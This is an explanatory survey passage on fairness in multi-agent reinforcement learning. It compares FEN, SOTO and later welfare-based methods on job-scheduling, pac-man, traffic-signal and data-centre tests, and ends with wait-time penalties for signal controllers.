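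The mutual information equals H(Z) − H(Z | O), and H(Z) depends only on the controller. A sub-policy can therefore affect only H(Z | O), the uncertainty about Z once the observation is known. To reduce this uncertainty, training gives the sub-policy a reward of log p(z | o) at each step, where p(z | o) is the probability that the controller would choose it given observation o. The reward is −0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and −1.39 when it is 0.25. Each sub-policy thus learns to take the agent to places where the controller tends to choose that sub-policy.

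This objective has no fairness term, so fairness comes from the controller's choices. After training, the controller mostly chose the selfish sub-policy when its agent was below the average and one of the others when it was above. In one game, Jiang and Lu plotted where the other three sub-policies took the agent. Each took it to a different part of the field, away from the resources, which left them to other agents.

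### Estimating the average by gossip

To compute its reward, each agent must know ū. In a small group, someone can simply collect the utilities and average them. For larger groups, Jiang and Lu use a gossip procedure, in which each agent starts with its own utility as its estimate ūᵢ of the average and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates:

ūᵢ ← ūᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (ūⱼ − ūᵢ), with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

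Here dᵢ is the number of neighbours that agent i has. Suppose three agents stand in a line with utilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.3, so the true average is 0.4. The middle agent has two neighbours, which makes both weights 1/3. After one round the estimates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and after two they are about 0.53, 0.4 and 0.27.

The weights are the same in both directions, so each exchange raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other, and the average of the estimates never changes. Xiao, Boyd and Lall prove in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights* that with these weights all estimates converge to the true average, even if the links between agents come and go, as long as the links that keep recurring connect the whole group. Their proof assumes fixed starting values, two-way links and no delays. FEN's utilities keep changing as the agents collect rewards, so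 its estimates have to track an average that changes too.

Gossip also requires agents to send messages. Zimmer and colleagues calculate the number per agent by multiplying the number of rounds by the number of recipients per round, and note that there should generally be more rounds than links between the two most distant agents. In their experiments with FEN, each agent sent 30 messages, with three recipients in each of ten rounds. One NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether the method should be called "decentralized", since agents still need one another's utilities, which are generally private.

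### Four agents and one resource

Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling test is a game on a 5 × 5 grid. Four agents move around the grid, each seeing only the cells next to its own, and one cell holds the resource. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in that cell, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The game tests whether agents can learn to take turns, but it is far simpler than a cloud, with no jobs of different sizes, no queues and no second resource such as memory. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over five training runs.

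| Agents trained on | Utilisation | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (selfish) | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Group's average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Group's minimum | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × average | 63% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
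| FEN's reward, no hierarchy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Equal turns on a fully used resource would give each agent 0.25. FEN came fairly close, whereas selfish agents let one of their number keep the cell. Their coefficient of variation of 1.57 is not far from 2, the highest possible value for four agents in the sample version. FEN gave up about six percentage points of utilisation, which is less than the standard deviation of 11 points among the runs with selfish agents. (When Zimmer and colleagues later reran the game, FEN's coefficient was higher and varied widely.)

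The inequity-aversion baseline comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), which set out to make agents cooperate where selfishness harms the group. In that study, agents that disliked having more than others learned to do their share of work for the common good, provided there were enough of them. Agents that disliked having less could sustain cooperation even in small numbers, by punishing those who broke it. Jiang and Lu write the reward as

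rᵢ − (α / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the first sum models envy and the second guilt. They took α = 5 and β = 0.05 from the earlier study and acknowledged that other values might change the result greatly.

This formula suits the game badly because it compares rewards within a single step, and only one agent can hold the resource at a time. The holder receives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and each of the other three receives −5/3. Even with equal turns, the agents would average about −1 per step, worse than the 0 they would get by leaving the resource alone. FEN compares averages over time, as turn-taking requires. Its advantage over this baseline is therefore weak evidence about envy and guilt in general.

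The agents trained on the group's minimum also fell far short of the highest possible minimum. Full use and equal turns would give every agent 0.25, but their worst-off agent got only 0.07. Jiang and Lu explain that individual agents find it hard to improve a score that depends on everyone. They also tried a single central policy that chose all four agents' moves, and it did worse still, with 12% utilisation when trained on the minimum and 61% when trained on the average. These comparisons show that FEN's reward was easier to learn from, but not that equal deviation from the average is a better goal than a high minimum.

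Jiang and Lu tested FEN's two parts separately. A single policy trained on the fair-efficient reward, without the hierarchy, was nearly as equal as the full method, with a coefficient of 0.22 against 0.17, but utilisation fell from 90% to 57%. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether the hierarchy might be enough without the special reward. Adding the hierarchy to the agents trained on the minimum raised utilisation from 47% to 62% but hardly changed the coefficient. In this game, at least, the reward accounted for most of the equality and the hierarchy for most of the output.

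### When sharing makes the group faster

Jiang and Lu's second test is about the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten pac-men of different sizes and speeds hunt three stationary ghosts. An agent that eats a ghost gets a reward of 1 and becomes larger and faster, and a new ghost appears elsewhere.

Here FEN increased both fairness and total output. Its agents collected 830 ghosts per episode, compared with 791 for selfish agents, and their coefficient of variation was 0.06, compared with 0.86. Individual agents ate between 79 and 94 ghosts under FEN, while selfish agents ate between 1 and 202. FEN's results with gossip were nearly the same, with a total of 841 ghosts and a coefficient of 0.07.

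The rules of the game help to explain the higher total. Jiang and Lu's settings imply that an agent reaches its maximum size and speed after eating between 22 and 28 ghosts. A selfish agent that eats 200 gets no faster from the last 170 or so, while others stay small and slow for the whole episode. When the early ghosts are shared, ten agents become fast. Processors and traffic signals do not speed up when their users get a fair share, so there is little reason to expect the same gain there.

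The gain is also small compared with the noise, since the selfish agents' total had a standard deviation of 62. The selfish agents could also have been trained better. Zimmer and colleagues later normalised the inputs and made other technical improvements to every method, and with these changes selfish agents did almost twice as well as Jiang and Lu's. The large improvement in equality is much harder to explain by chance.

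Without the hierarchy, FEN's agents shared the ghosts just as equally but collected only 251, and training took about 6,000 episodes instead of 300. The elaborate reward for the three extra sub-policies seems to have mattered less. When Jiang and Lu replaced those sub-policies with random movement after training, the total stayed at 834 and the coefficient rose only to 0.08, though the worst-off agent's catch fell from 79 to 66.

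In a third game, five agents gather gems of three types to make parts, and a finished product needs one part from each agent. FEN made 48 products, compared with 23 for the best baseline. This test favours equal division because the number of products equals the output of the least productive agent. It still shows that FEN can work when agents need different things, as long as all of them can reach every gem.

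### A surplus that nobody else can use

The fair-efficient reward penalizes an agent for having above-average utility even if no other agent could use what it gives up. Consider two distant intersections, where each one's utility is the share of its cars that get through without stopping. The quiet intersection has a utility of 0.8, and the busy one has 0.2, the highest it can reach. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, each agent receives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If the quiet signal starts stopping cars unnecessarily until its utility is also 0.2, each agent receives 0.2/0.1 = 2. Both rewards nearly triple, although no driver is better off.

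In FEN's defence, Jiang and Lu designed the reward for common resources, where other agents can take whatever one agent gives up. An agent that holds the machine 40% of the time has to step back before anyone else can have a turn, and the penalty for being above the average makes it do so. The reward also discourages waste through the factor ū/c. That factor is too weak in the example of the two intersections, but a larger ε would strengthen it. Once ε exceeds 0.4, the quiet signal earns more reward by letting its cars through. Equal turns on a fully used machine remain the best outcome for any ε, but a larger ε reduces the penalty for small inequalities and so gives agents less to learn from.

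This answer works for a processor that any customer can use, but not for a network of intersections, or for a cloud where one customer leaves memory free while the others are short of processors. An engineer could raise ε, but the right value depends on how much of the inequality is unavoidable, which is rarely known in advance.

Zimmer and colleagues similarly objected that FEN assumes equal access to resources, and tested this in the pac-man game. They changed the rules so that only the first two agents could collect one of the three resources. Those two should then collect more than the rest, since leaving that resource uncollected helps nobody, but under FEN they did not.

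Zimmer and colleagues also described how FEN can make a whole group perform worse. If several agents choose a poor sub-policy at the same moment, the average falls. Agents that chose the selfish sub-policy are then above the average and, as with the idle machine, would get more reward for matching a low average than for exceeding it. They switch to poor sub-policies too, and the average falls further. The researchers saw this vicious circle, as they call it, in several settings, including a grid of traffic signals on which FEN failed to converge.

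### What later work kept

Zimmer and colleagues dropped the fair-efficient reward, partly because a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee efficiency. They instead maximised a social welfare function over all users. They kept the idea that an agent should first learn to serve itself, and kept a separate selfish policy for this. They also tried FEN's own hierarchy with the generalised Gini function in place of its reward. In the pac-man game, those agents collected plenty but shared less equally than under the original FEN.

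*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) keeps a fairness reward for each agent but drops the hierarchy. In its main version, an agent's reward is the reduction in its squared distance from the average utility, divided by the number of agents. The sum of these rewards over all agents equals the reduction in the variance of their utilities. This provides the exact link between individual rewards and a group measure that FEN's reviewer had found lacking. An agent still needs to know only its own utility and the average.

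They also replaced FEN's ratio with a weighted sum of ordinary and fairness reward, with weight β on fairness. An agent still loses fairness reward by keeping a surplus that nobody else can use, but β now makes the weight of that loss explicit. In one version, separate networks estimate utility and fairness, and an operator can change β after training. A central allocator then collects the agents' estimates and chooses the best combination of actions that the available resources permit, which gives up the full decentralisation that Jiang and Lu had aimed for.

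Kumar and Yeoh reran FEN on adapted versions of its own games. In the job-scheduling game, FEN totaled about 95, but its worst-off agent got nothing. The version with separate networks totaled about 89, and its worst-off agent got 18. Kumar and Yeoh had to modify FEN to work with a central allocator, which Jiang and Lu had not designed it for, so the result is weak evidence about how FEN performs in its original setting.

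## Maximising a welfare function over all users

FEN's reward defines fairness as equal shares, so an engineer who prefers another definition has to design another reward. The alternative is to write down a single social welfare function over all users and train every agent to maximise it. Zimmer and colleagues favour this approach partly because it is transparent, since anyone can read the formula to see what the agents are trained to maximise.

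In the previous section's example of two distant intersections, the busy one has a utility of 0.2, the most it can reach, and the quiet one has 0.8. A generalised Gini function with weights of 1/2 and 1/4 scores the pair at 0.2/2 + 0.8/4 = 0.3. If the quiet signal stopped cars until its utility also fell to 0.2, the score would drop to 0.15, whereas the same change nearly tripled FEN's reward.

Researchers first tried the idea with a single controller. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a DQN that approximately maximises the generalised Gini function over the eight lanes of one simulated intersection. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this to two actor-critic methods, PPO and A2C. The fair versions of PPO and DQN balanced waiting times between directions better than the ordinary versions, though neither DQN did well on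 average waiting time.

### Users need not be agents

In FEN, every agent is its own user. Zimmer and colleagues distinguish agents from users. At each step the environment returns a list of D rewards, one per user, and each agent observes only the rewards of the users it is responsible for. A user can be a person or a group, so the agent at an intersection might be responsible for two roads or eight lanes. With one user per agent, the model reduces to the kind Jiang and Lu used.

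User k's utility is the expected discounted sum of that user's rewards, Jₖ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₖ,ₜ], where θ stands for the parameters of all the agents' policies together. The agents' common task is then to

maximise φ(J₁(θ), J₂(θ), …, J_D(θ)) over θ

where φ is the welfare function. The method needs only a φ with a slope (or, at kinks, a substitute for one), so it works with the generalised Gini function, with alpha-fairness and even with a plain total. Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. In their own experiments they use alpha-fairness with α = 0.9 and Gini weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that among nine users the worst-off counts 256 times as much as the best-off.

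### Turning welfare into a learning signal

An agent improves its policy by following the slope of φ with respect to its own parameters θᵢ. By the chain rule, that slope is

Σₖ (∂φ/∂uₖ) ∇Jₖ(θ)

The first factor is a weight, the amount by which welfare rises when user k gains a little. Under the generalised Gini function it is the weight that belongs to the user's current rank. Under alpha-fairness it is Jₖ^(−α), which is larger for users with less utility. The second factor is the ordinary policy gradient for user k, which an actor-critic method estimates from advantages. The whole sum therefore comes down to one number for each step, a welfare-weighted advantage:

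A_φ = Σₖ (∂φ/∂uₖ) Aₖ

Suppose three intersections in a row have utilities of −300, −200 and −100, with Gini weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the middle agent extends its green, the advantage is 4 for its own traffic, −3 for the worst-off intersection and 1 for the best-off. A selfish agent would learn to extend its green more often, and so would an agent trained on total utility, because the advantages add up to 2. The welfare-weighted advantage is −3/2 + 4/4 + 1/8 = −0.375, so an agent trained on the Gini function would learn to do so less often.

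Gini and alpha-fairness weights differ when users are almost equal. With utilities of 4.9 and 5, these Gini weights count the first user twice as much as the second, and the weights swap as soon as the users' order does. Alpha-fairness gives the two users nearly the same weight. However, the Gini function is less sensitive to bad estimates, since an error in a user's utility changes the weights only if it changes the ranking.

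Computing the true advantages would require a central critic with access to the whole state and every action. Zimmer and colleagues avoid this by having each agent train a critic on its own observations. The agent estimates its users' advantages as r + γV(o′) − V(o), where V is the critic's estimate and o and o′ are the current and next observations, and shares these estimates with other agents. With centralised training, each agent receives the estimates of all the others. In the fully decentralised version, it receives only its neighbours' estimates and sets the rest to zero.

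### A selfish network that advises a fair one

At each step, all agents that receive information from every other agent get the same welfare-weighted advantage. If it is low, none of them can tell whose action caused it, which is the credit-assignment problem again. An agent that has learned to keep its own queue short may even unlearn this because problems elsewhere lower its scores, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

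To remedy this, Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two policy networks, each with its own critic, in a design called SOTO ("self-oriented, team-oriented"). The self-oriented network learns only from the advantages of the agent's own users, so other agents' results do not affect its learning. The team-oriented network learns from the welfare-weighted advantage. Its inputs are the usual observations, the action probabilities that the self-oriented network recommends, and the neighbours' estimated utilities. The agent needs these utilities to determine whether its own users are better or worse off than the rest. When they are worse off, the team-oriented network can copy the self-oriented network's recommendation.

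Only one of the two networks acts at a time. At the start of each episode, and again after each batch of experience, the agent picks the self-oriented network with probability

β = max(1 − e/(0.5E), 0)

where e is the number of the current episode and E the total number. The probability starts at 1, is one half after a quarter of the training, and reaches zero halfway through. Only the network that acted learns from the batch. In the second half of training, the self-oriented network no longer changes, but it goes on advising the other.

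Zimmer and colleagues tested these choices in the pac-man game. A single network trained first on selfish and then on welfare-weighted advantages, with the same gradual switch, performed as well as SOTO at first but then lost what it had learned. When they left the self-oriented network at its random starting values, the team-oriented network did clearly worse, so the extra inputs alone do not explain SOTO's success. Fully training the self-oriented network before starting on the team-oriented one also worked, but it used experience less efficiently than the gradual switch.

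In operation, an agent sends its neighbours only its users' estimated utilities. It sends more during training: in a 3 × 3 grid of intersections with batches of 50 steps, about 10 to 12 numbers per step if training is centralised and 4 to 8 if it is fully decentralised, compared with 30 for FEN's gossip. The centralised count grows with the number of agents and would pass 100 in a 10 × 10 grid, somewhat more than gossip would need there. The decentralised count stays at eight or less.

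### What the convergence theorem covers

Zimmer and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, this way of learning shrinks the gap between current and best possible welfare roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates, until the gap falls within a certain radius. After that, it stays within the radius but need not shrink further. The result holds in the limit of very large batches. It also assumes that the utilities are concave functions of the policies' parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. If they are concave only near the starting point, the guarantee is only for a local optimum.

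The radius grows in proportion to

c₁ Ξ_J + c₂ (Ξ_A + Ξ_L)

where Ξ_J is the error in estimating users' utilities, Ξ_A is the error in estimating each agent's local advantages, and Ξ_L is the effect of an agent's actions on other agents' users, which the local critics leave out. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the welfare function and the size of the advantages. More data and better critics can reduce Ξ_J and Ξ_A. They cannot reduce Ξ_L, because it describes the environment: a signal that releases forty cars at once affects the next intersection however well its critic predicts its own queue. Zimmer and colleagues concede that nobody can reasonably neglect this term when agents depend on one another, though the effects may partly cancel once φ has weighted them.

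This limitation matters because the theorem is most precise when agents do not affect one another, and in that case there is no conflict between their users for a welfare function to settle. If Ξ_L is zero and each agent has one user, no agent can help or harm another's user. Since φ rises whenever anyone gains, each agent then does most for the group by serving its own user as well as possible. Selfish learning would therefore already maximise every increasing welfare function.

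The method can work better in practice than its proof suggests. The proof assumes that an agent's local advantage depends only on what that agent sees and does, and such a quantity has no effect, on average, on what other agents learn. But the estimates that agents exchange include measured rewards, which also depend on what their neighbours did. An agent can therefore learn something about the harm it causes its neighbours, though only experiments can show how much.

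### Nine intersections

The first of two application tests uses a 3 × 3 grid of intersections in SUMO, with one agent at each. Every intersection has four roads, eight lanes and four signal phases. An episode lasts 5,000 simulated seconds, and each agent chooses a phase every ten seconds. It observes its current phase and the queue and density of stopped cars on each lane. Its reward is the drop in accumulated waiting time at its intersection since the last decision. The nine intersections are the users, and fairness means low waits at all of them. Splitting each intersection into two roads, for 18 users, did not make the result fairer.

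Access to green time is unequal by design, since some intersections have more traffic than others. Bad decisions are also unusually harmful, because if the agents let queues block the grid completely, they cannot free it for the rest of the episode.

Zimmer and colleagues compared SOTO with selfish agents, FEN, and WQMIX, which trains agents on the team's total reward by combining their separate value estimates. They also compared it with signals that change at random and with a fixed cycle whose period they had optimised. SOTO used the Gini function because alpha-fairness could not be applied to the negative rewards.

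Selfish agents produced less total waiting than random signals but more than the fixed cycle. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that too much selfishness makes this task harder for everyone. SOTO reached the lowest waiting times with both centralised and fully decentralised training. The decentralised version also beat FEN and WQMIX on total waiting, the longest wait among the intersections and the coefficient of variation.

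It is less clear how much of this is due to SOTO's fairness objective. Unlike selfish agents, SOTO's agents exchange information and take one another's traffic into account. Agents trained to maximise only the unweighted total might also have learned not to send their neighbours too much traffic. WQMIX aims to maximise that total, but it differs from SOTO in too many other ways to isolate the effect of fairness. The grid test did not include SOTO with equal weights, which would have been the cleanest comparison. It also left out max-pressure control, which is harder to beat than a fixed cycle.

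FEN ended with the longest total waiting time of any method, longer even than random signals, although it spread the waiting more equally than they did. To find out why, Zimmer and colleagues trained its selfish sub-policy for 400 episodes before letting the controllers choose among sub-policies. During those episodes, FEN did about as well as selfish agents, but its performance dropped sharply once the controllers began to switch. The selfish sub-policy was no longer changing by then, so the drop must have come from the controllers choosing it less and less often.

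They say the probable cause is the vicious circle described in the previous section, in which agents lower their own performance to match a falling average. Negative rewards might be another cause, because FEN's formula favours inequality when utilities are negative. But that fault should have produced very unequal waits, and FEN's waits were more equal than those under random signals. The vicious circle fits this result better, because waits are long everywhere in a blocked grid.

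### Sixteen hosts on one network

The second application test moves to a simulated data centre, built on a test platform called Iroko. Sixteen hosts share a network of 20 switches, each with four ports, which makes 80 queues. One agent sits at each host and decides how much bandwidth the host may use. Its reward is

rᵢ = aᵢ − 2aᵢ · max q

where aᵢ is the host's bandwidth and max q is the longest queue anywhere in the network. While that queue is below one half, more bandwidth means more reward. Above one half, more bandwidth means less.

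Since the longest queue appears in every host's reward, one greedy host can lower the reward of all sixteen. This kind of dependence counts as an error in the theorem, so the test is demanding for agents with only local critics.

A fixed policy that gave every host the same optimised bandwidth was necessarily the most equal, so an engineer who cared only about equality would have no reason to use learning here. The fixed policy carried more traffic than random choices but less than every learning method except FEN. Zimmer and colleagues report that SOTO had a lower coefficient of variation than FEN and the random policy, and did very well on total bandwidth, with good results for both the best-served and the worst-served host.

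*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper on single controllers, found that the fair versions of PPO and A2C carried less traffic on average than the ordinary versions in the same kind of network. Its explanation was that a single policy can hardly maximise rewards and secure fairness at once.

### Taking turns with and without shared training

The findings reported for the two applications are mostly rankings. Exact figures come from a rerun of Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling game, in which four agents on a small grid must take turns in one cell. The "worst-off" and "best-off" columns give the share of time that the worst-off and best-off agents held the cell. If the cell were always in use and the agents took equal turns, each share would be 0.25. "Direct" agents use PPO to maximise the welfare function without SOTO's self-oriented network.

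| Training | Agents | Utilisation | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shared | Selfish | 100% | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Centralised | FEN, true average known | 93% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Centralised | Direct, Gini | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Centralised | SOTO, Gini | 91% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Centralised | Direct, alpha-fair | 90% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
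| Centralised | SOTO, alpha-fair | 94% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Decentralised | FEN with gossip | 72% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Decentralised | Direct, Gini | 79% | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Decentralised | SOTO, Gini | 87% | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Decentralised | Direct, alpha-fair | 71% | 1.36 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Decentralised | SOTO, alpha-fair | 94% | 1.61 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Depending on the welfare function, SOTO's coefficient of variation was 0.12 or 0.23 with centralised training and 1.07 or 1.61 with fully decentralised training. At 1.61, the agents were practically as unequal as selfish ones, and one of them held the cell 89% of the time.

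The likely reason is the short range of the messages. In this game only agents within one cell of each other count as neighbours, so an agent often learns without hearing from those it is keeping out. It counts their advantages as zero, and if no other agent is near, the sum includes only its own advantage. FEN's gossip could reach agents anywhere on the grid, which helped it in this comparison with decentralised SOTO. Decentralised SOTO did well at the nine intersections, where every agent always had two to four neighbours, and these were the agents whose traffic it affected most directly.

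The table also shows that a small problem does not require two networks, since direct agents did as well as SOTO when training was centralised. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents with a central critic shared the cell even more equally when trained on the Gini function, because their advantage estimates were less biased. In the ten-agent pac-man game, the central critics performed poorly and SOTO did far better, beating direct agents on both output and equality.

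SOTO also handled unequal access better than FEN. In the version of the pac-man game where only two agents could collect one of the resources, alpha-fair SOTO collected a lot of it. Its coefficient of variation was higher as a result, but no agent was worse off.

### Whether fair agents need a special design

*Fair Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Control* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025), co-written by one of SOTO's designers, went back to standard algorithms and adapted three multi-agent methods to the generalised Gini function. Each agent estimates a local value function while contributing to the common welfare. The researchers tested the methods on six traffic environments of different layout and complexity, again with intersections as the users. Standard methods, which maximise expected rewards, often treated some intersections much worse than others. The researchers reported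 that the adapted methods were consistently better in both efficiency and equity.

*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025), by the same researchers, gives more detail about one such adaptation outside traffic. This is FAPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent has one policy network and learns separately from local observations. A second version lets agents exchange information through an attention mechanism, which learns which messages to give weight to. In a game with three agents on a 5 × 2 grid, where moves have random results, both versions collected more than all the other methods and shared it more equally. FEN and SOTO did badly, and the researchers suggest this is probably because both suit problems in which agents need to know about their neighbours. FAPPO also did well in the pac-man game.

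That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that direct training on the welfare function did worse than SOTO in the same game. Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. Siddique and colleagues mention that independent learners needed less tuning, and a complicated method can suffer more than a simple one when people other than its developers set it up.

The formulas that Siddique and colleagues print do not explain why FAPPO shared more equally than ordinary independent PPO. They make each agent's utility depend only on its own policy. The gradient of welfare with respect to that policy is then the gradient of the agent's own utility times the weight for its rank, which changes the length of the update but not its direction. (Zimmer and colleagues noticed the same thing about SOTO's self-oriented network when each agent has a single user.) Concern for others must therefore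 enter through the advantage, which uses the team's reward in place of the agent's own. But if all agents share a single team reward, their utilities are identical and the Gini function has no differences to rank.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Designers who agree on a welfare function may still disagree about whether to average each user's results over many episodes and then compute welfare, or to compute welfare for each episode and then average the scores.

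Suppose two customers share a machine. The machine finishes ten jobs in a day if one customer has it the whole time, but only four for each customer if they split the day, because the changeovers take time. With Gini weights of 1/2 and 1/4, three possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Average jobs per day | Welfare of the averages | Average of the daily welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer every day | 10 and 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
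| Alternate days | 5 and 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Split every day | 4 and 4 | 3 | 3 |

Applying the welfare function to each customer's average return favours alternating. Calculating welfare each day and then averaging it favours splitting, and cannot distinguish taking turns from shutting one customer out for good, because the two look alike on any single day. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. SOTO's objective, φ(J(θ)), takes this form.

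Their argument is convincing for customers who come back every day, but much weaker for a driver who crosses an intersection once. A driver who waits ten minutes at a red light on Monday gains nothing when a different driver has a clear run on Tuesday, so the average of the daily welfare is the better guide for people like these. The choice of users therefore limits how fair an objective that averages over episodes can be.

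If every morning looks the same to an agent that has no memory and never acts at random, it must serve the same customer every day. Tossing a coin would give both customers an average of five jobs. Remembering who had the machine yesterday and alternating would give the same average without the risk of a long unlucky run. Siddique and colleagues prove in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies that use chance or past rewards can be fairer than policies that use neither.

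In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues raise a related objection to the whole approach. They argue that a single number merges how much inequality there is with who bears it, and that because it also rewards efficiency, welfare can rise without equals being treated more equally. They would rather require every agent's result to stay within a set distance of the mean. The machine example supports their objection when welfare is scored day by day. Scoring the welfare of the averages does reflect that one customer always loses, but even this score can rise while the gap widens, as long as the total grows enough. People who think equal customers have a claim to equal service will therefore want a constraint, while those who accept efficiency as part of fairness will not mind the wider gap.

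### Steps that never lower welfare

SOTO's theorem needs concave utilities. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption idealised and prove a different guarantee without it. Their objective is

J = E[Σᵢ U_α(ν + Vᵢ(s₀))]

where Vᵢ(s₀) is agent i's expected return from the starting state s₀, U_α is the alpha-fair curve, and ν is a positive constant that keeps its argument above zero. Each agent's advantage then enters the common signal divided by (ν + Vᵢ(s₀))^α. With α = 1 and ν = 1, an agent whose expected return is 4 counts four times as much as one whose expected return is 19.

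The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. A penalty keeps each new policy close to the old one. Xu and colleagues prove that welfare never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can raise the common welfare by changing its policy alone.

Maximising a welfare function removes one of the traps in FEN's reward. When a shared machine stands idle, the first agent to use some of the spare time now raises welfare, because nobody else loses. Other traps remain. Two neighbouring signals might be able to produce a green wave only by changing their timing together. If either change alone would lower welfare, the old timing is a Nash equilibrium and the agents may keep it.

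The guarantee also requires very cautious steps. The penalty depends on a constant that is about 716,000 for nine agents with γ = 0.99, α = 1, ν = 1 and advantages of at most 1. Xu and colleagues therefore derive two practical algorithms that approximate the penalty, one of them modelled on PPO. In two games that give agents an incentive to leave common chores to others or to overuse a shared resource, these algorithms achieved higher total rewards and fairer outcomes than the versions without fairness.

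Neither game resembles a traffic signal, and applying the method to one would not be simple. The theory assumes positive rewards, so waiting times would need an added constant, which would affect the trade-off. It also uses advantages that depend on the complete state. The objective computes welfare separately for each starting state before averaging, so it treats some forms of alternation as unfair. If the machine's two customers toss a coin after the day has begun, each has an expected return of five jobs. If the starting state already determines whose day it is, the returns are ten and zero, and the objective does not count what happens tomorrow.

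### Making a trained controller fairer

All these methods fix the welfare function before training starts, so a city that changed its definition of fairness would have to retrain its signals. Siddique and colleagues propose keeping the trained policy unchanged and adjusting its choices as it runs. The policy may have been trained only on the total reward. A second network, called QFair, learns to score each action by how much it would contribute to welfare, using recordings of the policy running with a little added exploration. During operation, the system multiplies the policy's action probabilities by factors that depend on these scores.

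The factors come from a trade-off between higher welfare and staying close to the original policy. The best solution to such a trade-off multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original policy gives the main road green with probability 0.9 and the side road 0.1, and after a long wait QFair scores the side road 3 points higher. The side road's probability is multiplied by e³, or about 20, relative to the main road's, and rises to 0.69 after rescaling.

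QFair requires a record of what each user has received so far, because the fairest action depends on it. If two customers are in otherwise identical situations, the one who went without yesterday should get the machine today. Siddique and colleagues therefore feed the accumulated rewards into the network along with the current state. The system must measure each user's reward separately while it runs, even if it needed only the total during training.

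They report substantially higher welfare across several domains with little loss of ordinary performance. However, the method corrects a single policy, and applying it to a group of agents would still require deciding who gathers the rewards and who computes the scores. Multiplying by a score also can't raise the probability of serving the side road if training has driven it to zero. If that probability is one in a million, the score must be very large before the waiting car gets a green light.

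## Penalising long waits at traffic signals

The traffic experiments in the previous section treated whole intersections as users. Much transport research on fairness starts instead from a single driver's wait at a signal. On this view, a controller is unfair if it makes someone wait extremely long, and the remedy is a reward that penalises the hundredth second of a wait more than the first. Such a reward does not need to compare users or compute a group average.

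### A charge that grows with the wait

Raeis and Leon-Garcia charge the controller at every time step, here taken as one second, for each car that is waiting. If car n has waited dₙ seconds so far, the reward is

r = −Σ (1 + α(2dₙ − 1))

where the sum runs over the waiting cars and α, which is zero or more, sets the weight of fairness. (This α is unrelated to the one in alpha-fairness.) With α = 0 the formula is the ordinary queue penalty. With α = 2, a car costs 3 in its first second, 7 in its second and 39 in its tenth.

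For a car that waits w seconds in all, d runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to w. The charges add up to

(1 + α) + (1 + 3α) + (1 + 5α) + … + (1 + (2w − 1)α) = w + αw²

because the first w odd numbers sum to w². Without discounting, the agent therefore minimises total waiting time plus α times the sum of the squared waits.

The formula penalises waiting every second, so it needs only a car's wait so far. The full wait is known only after the car has left, and by then it would be unclear which of the many decisions that contributed to it to penalise.

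Suppose two cars wait 10 seconds each under one signal plan, and 1 and 19 seconds under another. The total wait is 20 seconds either way, so training an agent on queues doesn't favour either plan. With α = 2, the total penalty is 2 × (10 + 2 × 100) = 420 for the first plan and (1 + 2 × 1) + (19 + 2 × 361) = 744 for the second.

Jain's index ranks the two plans the same way, at 1 for the equal waits and 400/(2 × 362), or about 0.55, for the unequal ones. If the total wait stays the same, a lower squared penalty always means a higher index, because both then depend only on the sum of the squares. The penalty also increases when waits are equal but long. If both cars wait five minutes, the cost rises from 420 to 360,600, while the index stays at 1. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn against aiming for the highest possible index, since equal waits could ruin the intersection's throughput.

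The growing penalty also ends the starvation of the lone side-road car in the first section. Under the same assumptions, the signal starts to change after the car has waited about 3 seconds if α = 2, 24 seconds if α = 0.01, and a little over three and a half minutes if α = 0.001. The car eventually gets a green light for any α above zero, because the penalty for its wait keeps rising while the penalty for stopping the main road stays the same.

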